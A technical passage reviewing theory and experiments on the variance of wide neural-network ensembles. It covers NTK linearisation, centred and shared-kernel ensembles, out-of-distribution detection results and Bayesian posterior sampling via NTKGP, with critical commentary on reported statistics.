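For classification, the proven bound is weaker. Plenk and colleagues show that the real and linearised networks differ by at most order $(\log h)^c/\sqrt h$ throughout training, for some constant $c$. Their result covers cross-entropy with the penalty on weight movement. A gap of this size is small enough to preserve the variance from function noise, but it could hide kernel noise.

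*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) compares the whole distribution of trained outputs with its infinite-width limit using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square gap achievable by pairing draws from the two distributions. For one hidden layer of width $h$ and a fixed training time, the squared distance is at most of order $\log h/h$. The standard deviations of two distributions never differ by more than their Wasserstein distance, so the ensemble's standard deviation must approach the value from function noise alone as $h$ grows.

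This bound also includes the rare seeds with a nearly singular kernel matrix, which make the exact linearised variance infinite only if training runs to the end. After a finite time $t$, a nearly singular matrix can enlarge a network's coefficients only by a factor proportional to $t$, so the variance is finite. Including these seeds adds a term to the bound that grows as $t^8$ but shrinks quickly with width.

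The bound is still too loose to show the effect of kernel noise, which changes the standard deviation by only about $1/h$ when function noise is present. Mosig García and colleagues expect a better rate is possible, because the squared distance before training is of order $1/h^2$. In an experiment with 10,000 sigmoid networks per width and a single training example, the distance fell roughly as a power of the width for widths from 2 to 256 units.

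It should be possible to calculate the nonlinear correction. Guillen and colleagues derive equations for the statistics of the higher-order kernels that govern training to order $1/h$. Their results match randomly sampled networks down to widths of about 20.

### Measured kernel movement

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the kernel changed when they trained fully connected networks on 500 MNIST digits. The table gives the size of the change relative to the initial kernel. The last two rows are extrapolations from width 512 at the two theoretical rates.

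| Width | Two layers of weights | Three layers of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.221 | 0.350 |
| 1024 | 0.141 | 0.222 |
| 2048 | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| 4096 | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| 4096, at a rate of $1/\sqrt h$ | 0.078 | 0.124 |
| 4096, at a rate of $1/h$ | 0.028 | 0.044 |

The measured change falls faster than $1/\sqrt h$ but more slowly than $1/h$. Between widths 512 and 4096, it is roughly proportional to $h^{-0.86}$ for the shallower network and $h^{-0.77}$ for the deeper one. From width 1024 on, the exponents are −0.97 and −0.83, so the shallower network comes close to the assumed rate. The deeper network may need to be wider to reach that rate, or its rate may be slower.

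At width 512, training on the 500 digits changes the kernel by 22 or 35 percent. In the one-point ReLU example, kernel values at the same width differ between seeds by about 8 percent. The two settings are not directly comparable, but the nonlinear correction is clearly not negligible compared with kernel noise at commonly used widths.

### Real and linearised ensembles compared

To test their bound on the variance directly, Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio

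$$R = \exp\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log\frac{\big|\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]-\mathrm{Var}[f^{\text{lin}}(x)]\big|}{V_{\text{kern}}(x)+V_{\text{int}}(x)}\right].$$

$R$ is the geometric mean, over familiar and OOD inputs, of the nonlinear correction divided by the two terms it might outweigh. In the exact example, the ratio at 90° is 1. $R$ would grow with width if the correction were of order $1/\sqrt h$, but it stayed bounded for fully connected networks with up to four layers of weights, trained on 100 MNIST images, and for convolutional networks with up to three, trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

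Even if the ratio is bounded, the correction can be as large as the kernel noise. The geometric mean can also hide large ratios at some inputs. For example, ratios of 0.01 and 100 have a geometric mean of 1.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained larger ensembles of ordinary counterparts to the linearised networks and measured their average variance on test images. The convolutional networks were trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the fully connected networks on 50,000 MNIST images.

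| Ensemble | CIFAR-10, linearised | CIFAR-10, ordinary | MNIST, linearised | MNIST, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.400 | 0.442 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Function noise only | 1.277 | 1.316 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Kernel noise only | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Interaction only | 0.443 | 0.505 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training raises the full ensemble's variance by about 10 percent and the centred ensemble's variance by 6 percent. The large gap between the full ensemble and the ensemble with only function noise remains. So the noise from random kernels still cancels much of the function noise in normally trained networks, even though the linear theory doesn't fully explain why.

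On the full MNIST dataset, the linear account is less accurate. Ordinary training raises the full variance from 0.05 to 0.08, an increase about three times as large as the kernel noise. The three ensembles stay in the same order, but using the linearised variance to estimate the real one would give an error of more than a third.

### Batches and data order

In practice, each training step uses a small random batch of examples. Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether this extra randomness matters by training networks on 1,000 MNIST images, either with all the images at every step or in batches of 100. The ensembles' accuracy was the same and their AUROC differed by at most 0.001 between the two methods, whether or not one of the noise sources was removed.

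For linearised networks, this result is guaranteed if training runs to the end. Every step, whatever the batch, moves the weights by a combination of the training examples' gradients. Only one set of weights reachable this way fits all the labels, so every order of batches leads to the same function. The experiment is informative because ordinary networks behaved the same way, but these networks were wide, had little training data, and stayed close to their linearised versions.

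### Sensitivity to a single weight

Longer training of a standard image network gives a very different result. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with separate random seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the random changes to the images. After one pass through the data, varying only one of these gave 25 to 40 percent less variance in test accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes, the difference had disappeared. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.158 percent when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 percent when all three did.

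Jordan then changed only one initial weight, multiplying it by 1.001. After 128 passes, the changed and unchanged networks predicted different classes for 5.14 percent of the test images. Two networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19 percent. Changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. Summers and Dinneen had found the same sensitivity in 2021 by changing a single bit.

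A linear model doesn't predict that a tiny change to one initial weight can alter the trained outputs as much as a new seed does. In a linearised network, the trained output depends smoothly on the initial weights. With a million weights, one weight contributes about a thousandth of the typical difference between seeds, so changing it by 0.1 percent should change the trained outputs by about a millionth of that difference. Linearised training can't widen this gap, because each step of stable training shrinks the difference between the outputs of two networks that share a kernel on the training data. The gradients must change during training for the gap to become as large as the difference between seeds.

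This undermines the idea that the random initial function and kernel cause the disagreement in such networks. Ensemble members that started from identical weights and only saw the data in a different order would disagree about as much. This also changes how to read Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that varying the data order as well as the initial weights added only 4 percent to the disagreement of language models. Their result shows that the effects of the two sources are not additive, but varying the data order alone might have produced nearly as much disagreement.

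The linear account may still describe part of the disagreement after short training. In Jordan's shorter runs, networks that differed in one initial weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 percent of images, while networks with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5 percent, so the full set of initial weights still had some effect beyond that of changing a single weight. Kobayashi and colleagues trained their WideResNet, a much larger image network, for only 10 to 30 passes at a far lower learning rate, which may be why removing initial noise still affected its OOD detection. Jordan also cites a 2019 study by Fort and colleagues in which initialisation mattered more than data order when the learning rate was below its optimum, but the results of other studies Jordan cites conflict on which matters more.

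Jordan's experiment counts changed class predictions on familiar images, whereas OOD detection depends on how disagreement differs between familiar and unfamiliar ones. A separate experiment with 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet is more relevant. After removing the noise from a finite test set, the standard deviation of accuracy across the networks was 0.034 percent on ordinary test images and 0.257 percent on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan connects this to an analysis of logistic regression by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which predictions depend more on the initial weights when the inputs lie outside the range of the training data, which is essentially how function noise works. The result suggests that ordinary networks still disagree more on inputs further from the training data, though accuracy over a whole dataset is a crude measure of disagreement.

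### Ensembles that learn features

Mean-field scaling replaces the output's prefactor of $1/\sqrt h$ with $1/h$ and multiplies the learning rate by $h$. The initial output is then an average of $h$ random terms with mean zero, so it is of order $1/\sqrt h$ and vanishes as the network widens. But the weights move by amounts comparable to their initial size, so the hidden units adapt to the task at any width, which is called feature learning. The maximal-update parameterisation achieves the same in deep networks.

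In the exact example, mean-field scaling removes the width from the formula for the kernel:

$$\Theta_{\text{end}}^2 = \Theta_0^2+4\,(y^2-f_0^2).$$

For a label of 1, the kernel now grows from 2 to about 2.83, regardless of the network's width. The variance at 90° from the training point is $1/h$ before training and $\sqrt{1+y^2}/h$ afterwards. With a label of $y=3$ and a width of $h=500$, the variance after training is 0.006, compared with about 1 under the NTK parameterisation.

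| | NTK parameterisation | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Initial function | stays finite as width grows | vanishes as $1/\sqrt h$ |
| Kernel during training | constant at infinite width | changes at any width |
| Ensemble variance | approaches $V_{\text{func}}$ | vanishes as $1/h$ |

Infinitely wide feature-learning networks all compute the same function after training, so an ensemble of them has no variance. At finite width, the variance shrinks as the networks get wider. This need not harm OOD detection, because the AUROC stays the same if the variance shrinks by the same factor at every input. But the variance is a poor absolute measure of uncertainty, since widening the networks reduces it without adding any data.

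This variance is harder to calculate than in the linear case. With a fixed kernel, kernel noise makes the members' predictions differ, but the predictions don't affect the kernel. In a feature-learning network, a member that happens to have larger errors also changes its kernel more, which affects its later predictions. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that earlier theories left out this feedback, and they include it in their equations for the fluctuations.

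*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports experiments that partly fit the theory. Early in training on fresh data, wide networks of different widths made nearly the same prediction at each test input. On a simple image task, this held until the end of training. The variance due to initialisation was inversely proportional to width. On ImageNet and in language modelling, however, differences between widths grew as training went on. Averaging an ensemble removed the variance but not all of the difference between widths. Ensembles of narrow networks still performed worse than a single wide network, so narrow networks share errors that do not show up in the ensemble's variance.

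These findings are compatible with Jordan's. The extreme sensitivity to a single weight means any small source of noise can trigger the full disagreement, while the width may determine its size. Repeating the single-weight experiment at several widths would test this.

In the language models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, disagreement fell much more slowly than $1/h$. At fixed depth, a model with ten times the parameters is about three times as wide, so a variance proportional to $1/h$ would fall to about a third. Instead, 63 to 83 percent of the disagreement remained. Their models may also have grown in depth, and their measure of disagreement isn't exactly the variance, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these models are still far from the wide limit.

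## Removing one noise source and measuring detection

An experimenter can also remove function noise or kernel noise from ordinary networks without linearising them. Kobayashi and colleagues did both in 2022 and measured how well the resulting ensembles detect OOD inputs. Detection improved for some combinations of network and dataset but not for others, although they describe the outcome in the abstract as "improved OOD detection".

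### How to build the two ensembles

For a centred ensemble, draw each member's initial weights $\theta_0$ as usual, keep a frozen copy of them, and train the difference

$$f^{\text{centred}}(x) = f(x,\theta)-f(x,\theta_0)$$

to fit the labels. The difference starts at zero for every input. The frozen copy has no trainable weights, so the kernel is the same as without it.

The initial function must be subtracted during training. In the earlier example with two infinitely wide networks, network A's output at the training example started at 0.40 and ended at the label, 1.00. Subtracting its initial function only after training would give 0.60 there instead of 1.00.

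For a shared-kernel ensemble, draw one set of initial weights $\theta_c$ and start every member from it. Subtract the function that these weights compute, and give each member $m$ its own frozen random network $g_m$:

$$f^{\text{shared}}_m(x) = f(x,\theta)-f(x,\theta_c)+g_m(x).$$

All members now have the same gradients at the start and differ only in $g_m$.

At infinite width, centring removes all of the disagreement, while sharing the kernel leaves it unchanged. In the same example, the final predictions of networks A and B for the input at 60° were 0.88 and 0.44. Centring both networks changes both predictions to 0.47. A shared-kernel ensemble that uses the two initial functions as its frozen networks still predicts 0.88 and 0.44. In the linear account, any difference between a shared-kernel ensemble and a standard one is therefore an effect of finite width.

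At finite width, centring leaves the variance from kernel noise, and sharing the kernel leaves the variance from function noise. Sharing the kernel can raise the variance severalfold, probably because each member then also has to correct $g_m$ with the kernel of an unrelated network.

Neither recipe removes disagreement that arises during training, such as the effect of data order in long runs like Jordan's.

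### What they cost

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, use the same subtraction for a single network. Storing the initial weights doubles the memory, and each prediction needs an extra forward pass (one evaluation of a network). Training needs no extra gradients, so they judge that the method uses fewer resources overall than a second trained network.

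A centred ensemble of $M$ members thus needs $2M$ forward passes per input. A shared-kernel ensemble needs $2M+1$ for its mean prediction but only $2M$ for its variance, because $f(x,\theta_c)$ is the same for every member and cancels. A standard ensemble of $2M$ members also needs $2M$ passes, so it would be the fair comparison at prediction time, although it takes twice as much training. Kobayashi and colleagues instead compare ensembles with equal numbers of trained members.

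There are other ways to start at zero. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization*, describe mirrored initialisation, which gives two networks the same initial weights and trains

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(f(x,\theta_1)-f(x,\theta_2)\big).$$

The factor $1/\sqrt2$ keeps the initial kernel equal to that of one network. Mirrored initialisation needs no frozen copy, but it doubles the number of weights to train.

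Setting the last layer's weights to zero changes the kernel. In a network with one hidden layer, each term in the first layer's contribution to the NTK is multiplied by a squared output weight, so the contribution vanishes when those weights are zero. A very wide network would then learn as if only its last layer were trained. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also reject this shortcut.

### Small networks on the full datasets

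The first full-data experiment used fully connected networks with three layers of weights and width 1024, trained on 50,000 MNIST digits. The second used convolutional networks with three layers of weights and 256 channels, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each ensemble had five members. Training minimised squared error with batches of 1,000 images, and the score was the variance of the outputs.

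For the digit networks, the OOD inputs came from Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), EMNIST (handwritten letters) and KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters):

| MNIST ensemble | Accuracy | AUROC, clothing | AUROC, letters | AUROC, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.70% | 0.974 | 0.930 | 0.991 |
| Centred | 94.43% | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.962 |
| Shared-kernel | 97.48% | 0.988 | 0.943 | 0.995 |

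Sharing the kernel improved detection on all three sets and raised accuracy. With clothing images as the OOD set, the standard ensemble misranked 2.6 percent of the pairs of familiar and OOD images, and the shared-kernel ensemble misranked 1.2 percent. Centring nearly tripled the standard ensemble's rate, to 7.6 percent.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that kernel noise is a poor signal on MNIST and worsens detection by the standard ensemble, which contains both kinds of noise. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because kernel noise contributes only about 0.01, so removing it can't by itself raise the variance on test images from 0.08 to 0.22. The recipe must also have changed what remains of the initial functions after training, probably because each member corrects its frozen network with an unrelated kernel.

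For the photograph networks, the OOD inputs included SVHN (photographs of house numbers), LSUN and iSUN (photographs of scenes), TinyImageNet (small photographs of many kinds of objects) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in the style of CIFAR-10 but with other classes):

| CIFAR-10 ensemble | Accuracy | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.68% | 0.557 | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.557 |
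| Centred | 57.03% | 0.554 | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.791 | 0.548 |
| Shared-kernel | 58.83% | 0.455 | 0.864 | 0.845 | 0.858 | 0.536 |

Here the standard ensemble did best on every set, and both interventions lowered accuracy. Against house numbers, the shared-kernel ensemble did worse than chance. In 54.5 percent of pairs, it gave the CIFAR-10 photograph a higher variance than the house number, so a detector would flag the familiar image first.

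Low contrast may be part of the reason. Photographs of house numbers tend to be smoother and lower in contrast than CIFAR-10 images, so after the usual normalisation they lie closer to the origin, where function noise is small in simple networks. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

For LSUN, the standard ensemble's AUROC is higher than both of the others, so it can't be an average of the two. This can happen because the shared-kernel ensemble's variance is not simply a part of the standard ensemble's. On CIFAR-10, correcting the initial functions with an unrelated kernel evidently leaves quite a different pattern from correcting them with each network's own kernel, and the average variance on test images rose from 0.03 to 0.19.

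### Linearised and ordinary training on 1,000 images

Because the training set had only 1,000 images, Kobayashi and colleagues could also compute linearised ensembles for the same networks. The linearised shared-kernel ensemble used the average of its members' kernels, while the ordinary linearised ensemble used the recipe above, with the kernel of a single random network. Each cell lists the result for linearised training first, then ordinary training.

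| Ensemble | MNIST accuracy | AUROC, clothing | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5%, 91.4% | 0.962, 0.971 | 36.4%, 39.7% | 0.532, 0.516 | 0.809, 0.789 |
| Centred | 89.7%, 89.7% | 0.935, 0.937 | 37.2%, 37.5% | 0.567, 0.562 | 0.693, 0.691 |
| Shared-kernel | 91.3%, 90.7% | 0.978, 0.978 | 30.9%, 30.5% | 0.510, 0.509 | 0.764, 0.758 |

On each of the eight OOD sets, ordinary training changed the AUROC by at most 0.006 for the centred and shared-kernel ensembles and by at most 0.022 for the standard ensemble. So the linear account describes both the size of the variance in these networks and which inputs it flags.

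A fourth ensemble isolated the interaction variance. Its members share a kernel, and each starts from the function

$$g(x) = \hat\Theta(x,X)\,\bar\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X),$$

which extends a network's initial outputs at the training inputs to other inputs through that network's own random kernel. On CIFAR-10, the linearised version reached 0.591 against house numbers, the best of the four, but only 0.683 against LSUN, the worst. Computing $g$ requires inverting a matrix whose size grows with the dataset, so it isn't practical at scale.

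Centring also helped detect house numbers in these small runs, raising the AUROC from 0.532 to 0.567 with linearised training. It no longer helped on 50,000 images, where the AUROC was 0.557 without centring and 0.554 with it.

Kobayashi and colleagues propose using quick linearised runs on a subset of the data to predict how a fully trained ensemble will perform. The small runs predicted the order of the three ensembles against LSUN and clothing, but not the drop of the shared-kernel ensemble to 0.455 against house numbers.

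### A possible confound in the accuracies

The lower accuracy of the centred ensembles on MNIST is surprising, because theory suggests that random initial functions hurt. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a single infinitely wide network trained on $n$ examples with $d$ input dimensions, the initial function prevents the squared error from falling faster than about

$$n^{-3/(d+3)},$$

even if the target function is very smooth and training stops at the best moment. For MNIST, with $d=784$ pixels, the exponent is about 0.004, so ten times as much data would reduce this bound by less than 1 percent. A network that starts at zero can achieve a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$ for targets that suit the kernel. Chen and colleagues conclude that starting at zero is better, and also that NTK theory may not fully explain why real networks perform so well.

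Averaging a large ensemble removes most of this harm, because opposite initial functions are equally likely and cancel. Large standard and centred ensembles therefore have the same mean prediction after the same amount of linearised training. In a small standard ensemble, some noise remains after averaging, so it should usually be slightly less accurate than a centred one. In the linearised MNIST runs, however, the standard ensemble was 91.5 percent accurate and the centred one 89.7 percent, a gap several times the reported standard deviations.

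The stopping rule could explain this. Kobayashi and colleagues trained the linearised networks until the squared error on the training set fell below 0.01. They set the target to 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for each of the other nine. These targets have a mean square of 0.09, which is exactly the error a centred network starts with. A standard network's initial outputs typically have a variance of around 1 or more, so its initial error is at least about ten times larger. If each network stopped training as soon as it reached the threshold, the centred ones trained for less time and learned less of the label patterns that take longer to fit.

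The same difference could lower the centred ensemble's AUROC. Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula implies that stopping a centred ensemble early leaves its members disagreeing on their training examples, which would make familiar inputs harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. Repeating the MNIST experiment with equal training times would show how much of the drop from 0.974 to 0.924 comes from kernel noise.

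A simpler explanation for the shared-kernel ensemble's low accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images is that its averaged prediction keeps more variance. Averaging ten independent members leaves a tenth of their variance in the prediction. With linearised training, this remaining variance is 0.128 for the shared-kernel ensemble and 0.040 for the standard one.

### Larger networks

Kobayashi and colleagues then applied the recipes to WideResNet 28-10, a 28-layer convolutional network with ten times the usual number of channels. They trained ensembles of eight on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), for 10 passes with cross-entropy or 30 with squared error. They do not claim that their theory covers these networks. The results are averages over five seeds:

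| Loss | Ensemble | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | LSUN | TinyImageNet | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Standard | 89.36% | 0.830 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.860 | 0.883 |
| | Centred | 89.56% | 0.831 | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.862 | 0.885 |
| | Shared-kernel | 89.01% | 0.827 | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
| Squared error | Standard | 77.94% | 0.739 | 0.863 | 0.823 | 0.795 | 0.813 |
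| | Centred | 77.88% | 0.739 | 0.880 | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| | Shared-kernel | 75.34% | 0.707 | 0.841 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.761 |

Kobayashi and colleagues report a "significant advantage" for the centred ensemble on most of the OOD sets. Its AUROC was higher than the standard ensemble's in seven of the ten comparisons, equal in two and lower in one. With cross-entropy, however, the largest gain was 0.004.

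They counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.2. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the intervention has no effect. At this threshold, a useless intervention would pass up to one comparison in five on average. In an ordinary t-test on the rounded averages and standard deviations, only three of the seven gains pass the usual threshold of 0.05: LSUN with cross-entropy, and SVHN and TinyImageNet with squared error. Only the gain on SVHN with squared error, from 0.863 to 0.880, remains significant after correcting for testing ten differences.

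Unlike on MNIST, the standard and centred ensembles were about equally accurate in these comparisons, so differences in how well they learned the task are unlikely to explain the gains.

In the appendix, Kobayashi and colleagues repeat the experiment on CIFAR-100. With cross-entropy, the three ensembles stayed within 0.005 of one another on SVHN, TinyImageNet and iSUN. With squared error, the shared-kernel ensemble was the best on three of the sets:

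| CIFAR-100 ensemble, squared error | SVHN | LSUN | TinyImageNet | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.741 | 0.715 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| Centred | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.725 |
| Shared-kernel | 0.740 | 0.729 | 0.749 | 0.730 |

On CIFAR-10, the same recipe, architecture and loss had lowered the AUROC by 0.022 to 0.052. But the target scale changed as well as the dataset, because Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied the targets by 10 for CIFAR-100 with squared error. In the linear account, this multiplies the variance from kernel noise by 100 and leaves the variance from function noise unchanged. Most of the standard ensemble's variance would then come from kernel noise, so centring would change little and sharing the kernel would change a lot. The results fit this pattern, with gains of at most 0.005 from centring and up to 0.014 from sharing the kernel. Rerunning the CIFAR-10 experiment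 with the larger targets would show whether the scale or the dataset reversed the result.

### Whether removing noise helps

The next table shows the change in AUROC from the standard ensemble, averaged over each experiment's OOD sets. The CIFAR-100 OOD sets are the ones named above. The last row is for ensembles of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained on images of clothing and tested on digits, letters and Japanese characters.

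| Network and training data | Loss | Centred | Shared-kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Squared error | −0.045 | +0.010 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Squared error | −0.055 | −0.036 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | +0.002 | −0.004 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Squared error | +0.007 | −0.035 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Squared error | +0.004 | +0.008 |
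| AlexNet, Fashion-MNIST | Cross-entropy | +0.008 | −0.005 |

Centring improved detection on average in all five experiments with larger networks, which is the best evidence for the claim that it helps. But the OOD sets within an experiment are not independent tests, because they share the same ensembles and familiar images. One lucky group of networks can therefore produce a gain on all of them. The average gains are also below 0.01, while centring lowered the score by about 0.05 in both of the smaller networks.

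The choice of loss mattered far more than centring. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with WideResNet, the standard ensemble's average AUROC was 0.066 higher with cross-entropy than with squared error, about nine times the larger of the two gains from centring. Training lengths also differed, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

The averages also hide differences between kinds of OOD input. For the AlexNet ensembles, sharing the kernel raised the AUROC against digits from 0.868 to 0.880 but lowered it against letters from 0.856 to 0.838. A practitioner would therefore need examples of the expected OOD inputs to choose between the ensembles, and the choice could be wrong for inputs of another kind.

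Removing noise therefore does not reliably improve detection. The experiments do support Kobayashi and colleagues' narrower claim that the two noise sources carry different inductive biases, so removing one changes which inputs the ensemble flags. In the small networks, the change was large enough to matter in practice. Kobayashi and colleagues "do not claim competitive OOD performance" for these networks, which reached only 63 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

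### Later uses

There seems to be no published replication of these AUROC tests. Later work uses similar constructions, but mostly for other purposes.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues centre a single network to stop its prediction from depending on the seed, which centring achieves at infinite width. They also add a chosen function $m(x)$ in place of the random one. In one experiment, using a network already trained on a related task as $m$ lowered the test error, most clearly with 20 or fewer training examples. In the wide limit, an ensemble of their networks would have no variance, so it would make a poor detector. In practice, the variance from kernel noise shrinks as the network widens but keeps its pattern across inputs, so a centred ensemble can still rank inputs as long as numerical errors and unfinished training don't obscure that pattern.

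*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) treats the randomness from initialisation as an error to reduce. Averaging $m$ networks reduces the variance from this source to $1/m$ of a single network's. Less disagreement between seeds makes predictions more stable, but a detector based on variance relies on that disagreement to flag unfamiliar inputs.

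*Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes a method closer to the shared-kernel ensemble. The method builds an ensemble of networks linearised around one trained network, so all members use the same gradients. If the linearised problem has an exact solution, every member reaches the same training loss. The shared kernel comes from a trained network, so it can reflect features learned from the data, whereas the 2022 recipe starts every member from random weights.

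## Changing the initial noise to obtain a Bayesian posterior

Bobby He and colleagues add a specific kind of noise to the members of a wide ensemble to turn them into samples from a Bayesian posterior. The variance at an input then measures how uncertain an observer with a known prior should be after seeing the training set. The prior is the observer's distribution over functions before seeing any data.

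### Why a standard wide ensemble is not a posterior

A linearised network is a linear regression with one coefficient per weight. Its initial function has random coefficients for the last layer and zeros for all earlier layers, but training changes the coefficients of every layer. This is inconsistent with Bayesian inference, because a coefficient that is certain to be zero under the prior stays zero whatever the data, and a coefficient that is uncertain would take random values in samples from the prior.

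In terms of kernels, the initial functions have covariance $K$, but training corrects them using $\Theta$. If the same kernel $k$ did both jobs, the trained network

$$f_0(x)+k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big)$$

would be an exact sample from the Gaussian process posterior with kernel $k$. He and his co-authors trace this recipe to astrophysics, where Hoffman and Ribak used it in 1991 to simulate random fields that match a set of observations.

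As Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues explain, the output of a single trained network can be interpreted as the posterior mean under a prior with kernel $\Theta$ and mean $f_0$. The members of a standard ensemble have different prior means, so the ensemble's variance measures how much their posterior means differ but leaves out the uncertainty that remains in each posterior.

Lee and his co-authors had already noted that the ensemble is a posterior only if $K$ and $\Theta$ are proportional. For the ensemble's mean to be a posterior mean whatever the training inputs are, the prior covariance must be a multiple of $\Theta$. In the bias-free ReLU network with one training point, no multiple gives the ensemble's variance at every test input. For a test input of norm 1 directly opposite the training point, the ensemble's variance is 1 and $\Theta(x,x)$ is 2, so the multiple would have to be ½. But at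 60° from the training point, this prior gives a variance of 0.778, while the ensemble's is 0.648. We could construct a prior that fits one particular training set, but it would have to change whenever we added an example.

### Two ways to match the kernels

The simplest fix is to train only the last layer. The training kernel is then $K$, the same as the covariance of the initial functions, so the ensemble samples the posterior with kernel $K$. But the hidden layers keep their random weights and never learn useful features. Starting the last layer at zero instead gives every member the same initial function, so the ensemble produces the posterior mean without the spread.

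He and his co-authors train all layers and supply the missing random coefficients instead. They draw a second, independent set of weights, set its last layer to zero, and call the result $\theta^*$. Each member then becomes

$$\tilde f(x,\theta)=f(x,\theta)+\delta(x),\qquad \delta(x)=\nabla f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\theta^*.$$

$\delta$ is frozen during training, so it doesn't change the kernel. In the NTK parameterisation, the entries of $\theta^*$ outside the last layer are independent with variance 1. The covariance of $\delta$ is therefore the sum of gradient products over all layers except the last, which is $\Theta-K$ at infinite width. In this limit $\delta$ is also independent of $f_0$, so the covariance of $f_0+\delta$ is $K+(\Theta-K)=\Theta$. If the last layer of $\theta^*$ were not set to zero, $K$ would be counted twice.

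For the bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer,

$$\delta(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac2h}\sum_{i:\;w_i\cdot x>0}a_i\,(\tilde w_i\cdot x),$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the second draw of the first-layer weights. About half of the units are active at any input, so $\delta$ has variance 1 at an input of norm 1. The initial function has the same variance there, and together they give $\Theta(x,x)=2$.

The full algorithm repeats these steps for each member:

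1. Draw initial weights $\theta_0$ and a second set of weights, and zero the last layer of the second set to get $\theta^*$.
2. Define $\delta(x)=\nabla f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\theta^*$ and freeze it.
3. If the labels are noisy, add a random error to each label once, before training.
4. Train $f(x,\theta)+\delta(x)$ from $\theta_0$, with a penalty on the distance from $\theta_0$ if the labels are noisy.
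5. Predict with the trained $f$ plus the same $\delta$.

He et al. call the target of this procedure the NTKGP posterior, because its prior is a Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta$. Computing $\delta$ at one input takes about as much work as three forward passes. For a fixed training set, the values can be computed once and stored, so training takes hardly any more computation. An OOD detector, however, has to compute $\delta$ at every new input, unless another network is trained to imitate the ensemble. Each member also needs three sets of weights in memory instead of one.

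Other methods give the same posterior. One subtracts $f_0$, as in a centred ensemble, and adds a random draw $\nabla f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\tilde\theta$ with no layer set to zero. Zanger and colleagues use a modified form of random network distillation, which trains one network to imitate a frozen random one. Some later methods use the kernel of a trained network instead. The linearised ensembles in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* approximately sample the corresponding posterior. *AdaptNTK* (2026) puts that kernel directly into the Gaussian process variance formula to choose new training examples for models of atomic forces.

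### The ordering of the variances

He and his co-authors prove that, at infinite width and without label noise,

$$V_{\text{NTKGP}}(x)\;\ge\;V_{\text{standard}}(x)\;\ge\;V_{\text{last layer}}(x)$$

at every input. Both inequalities have a short explanation. Training applies the same correction to $f_0$ and $\delta$, which are independent, so the NTKGP variance is the standard variance plus the variance of what remains of $\delta$. For the other inequality, recall that the standard variance is the mean squared error of reconstructing $f_0(x)$ from its values at the training inputs. Because $f_0$ has covariance $K$, the best linear reconstruction uses $K$, as last-layer training does. Reconstructing with $\Theta$ can only do worse.

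With one training point $x_1$ and a test input of norm 1, the variances are:

| Angle | Last layer only | Standard | NTKGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.716 |
| 60° | 0.629 | 0.648 | 1.556 |
| 90° | 0.899 | 0.924 | 1.949 |
| 120° | 0.988 | 1.007 | 1.998 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

At 60°, for example, the NTKGP variance is $\Theta(x,x)-\Theta(x,x_1)^2/\Theta(x_1,x_1)=2-0.942^2/2=1.556$. The standard ensemble is much closer to the last-layer posterior than to the NTKGP posterior. The slight rise above the initial variance at 120° disappears, as it must for a true posterior. The blind spot along the training ray remains because $\delta$ also grows in proportion to the input's norm.

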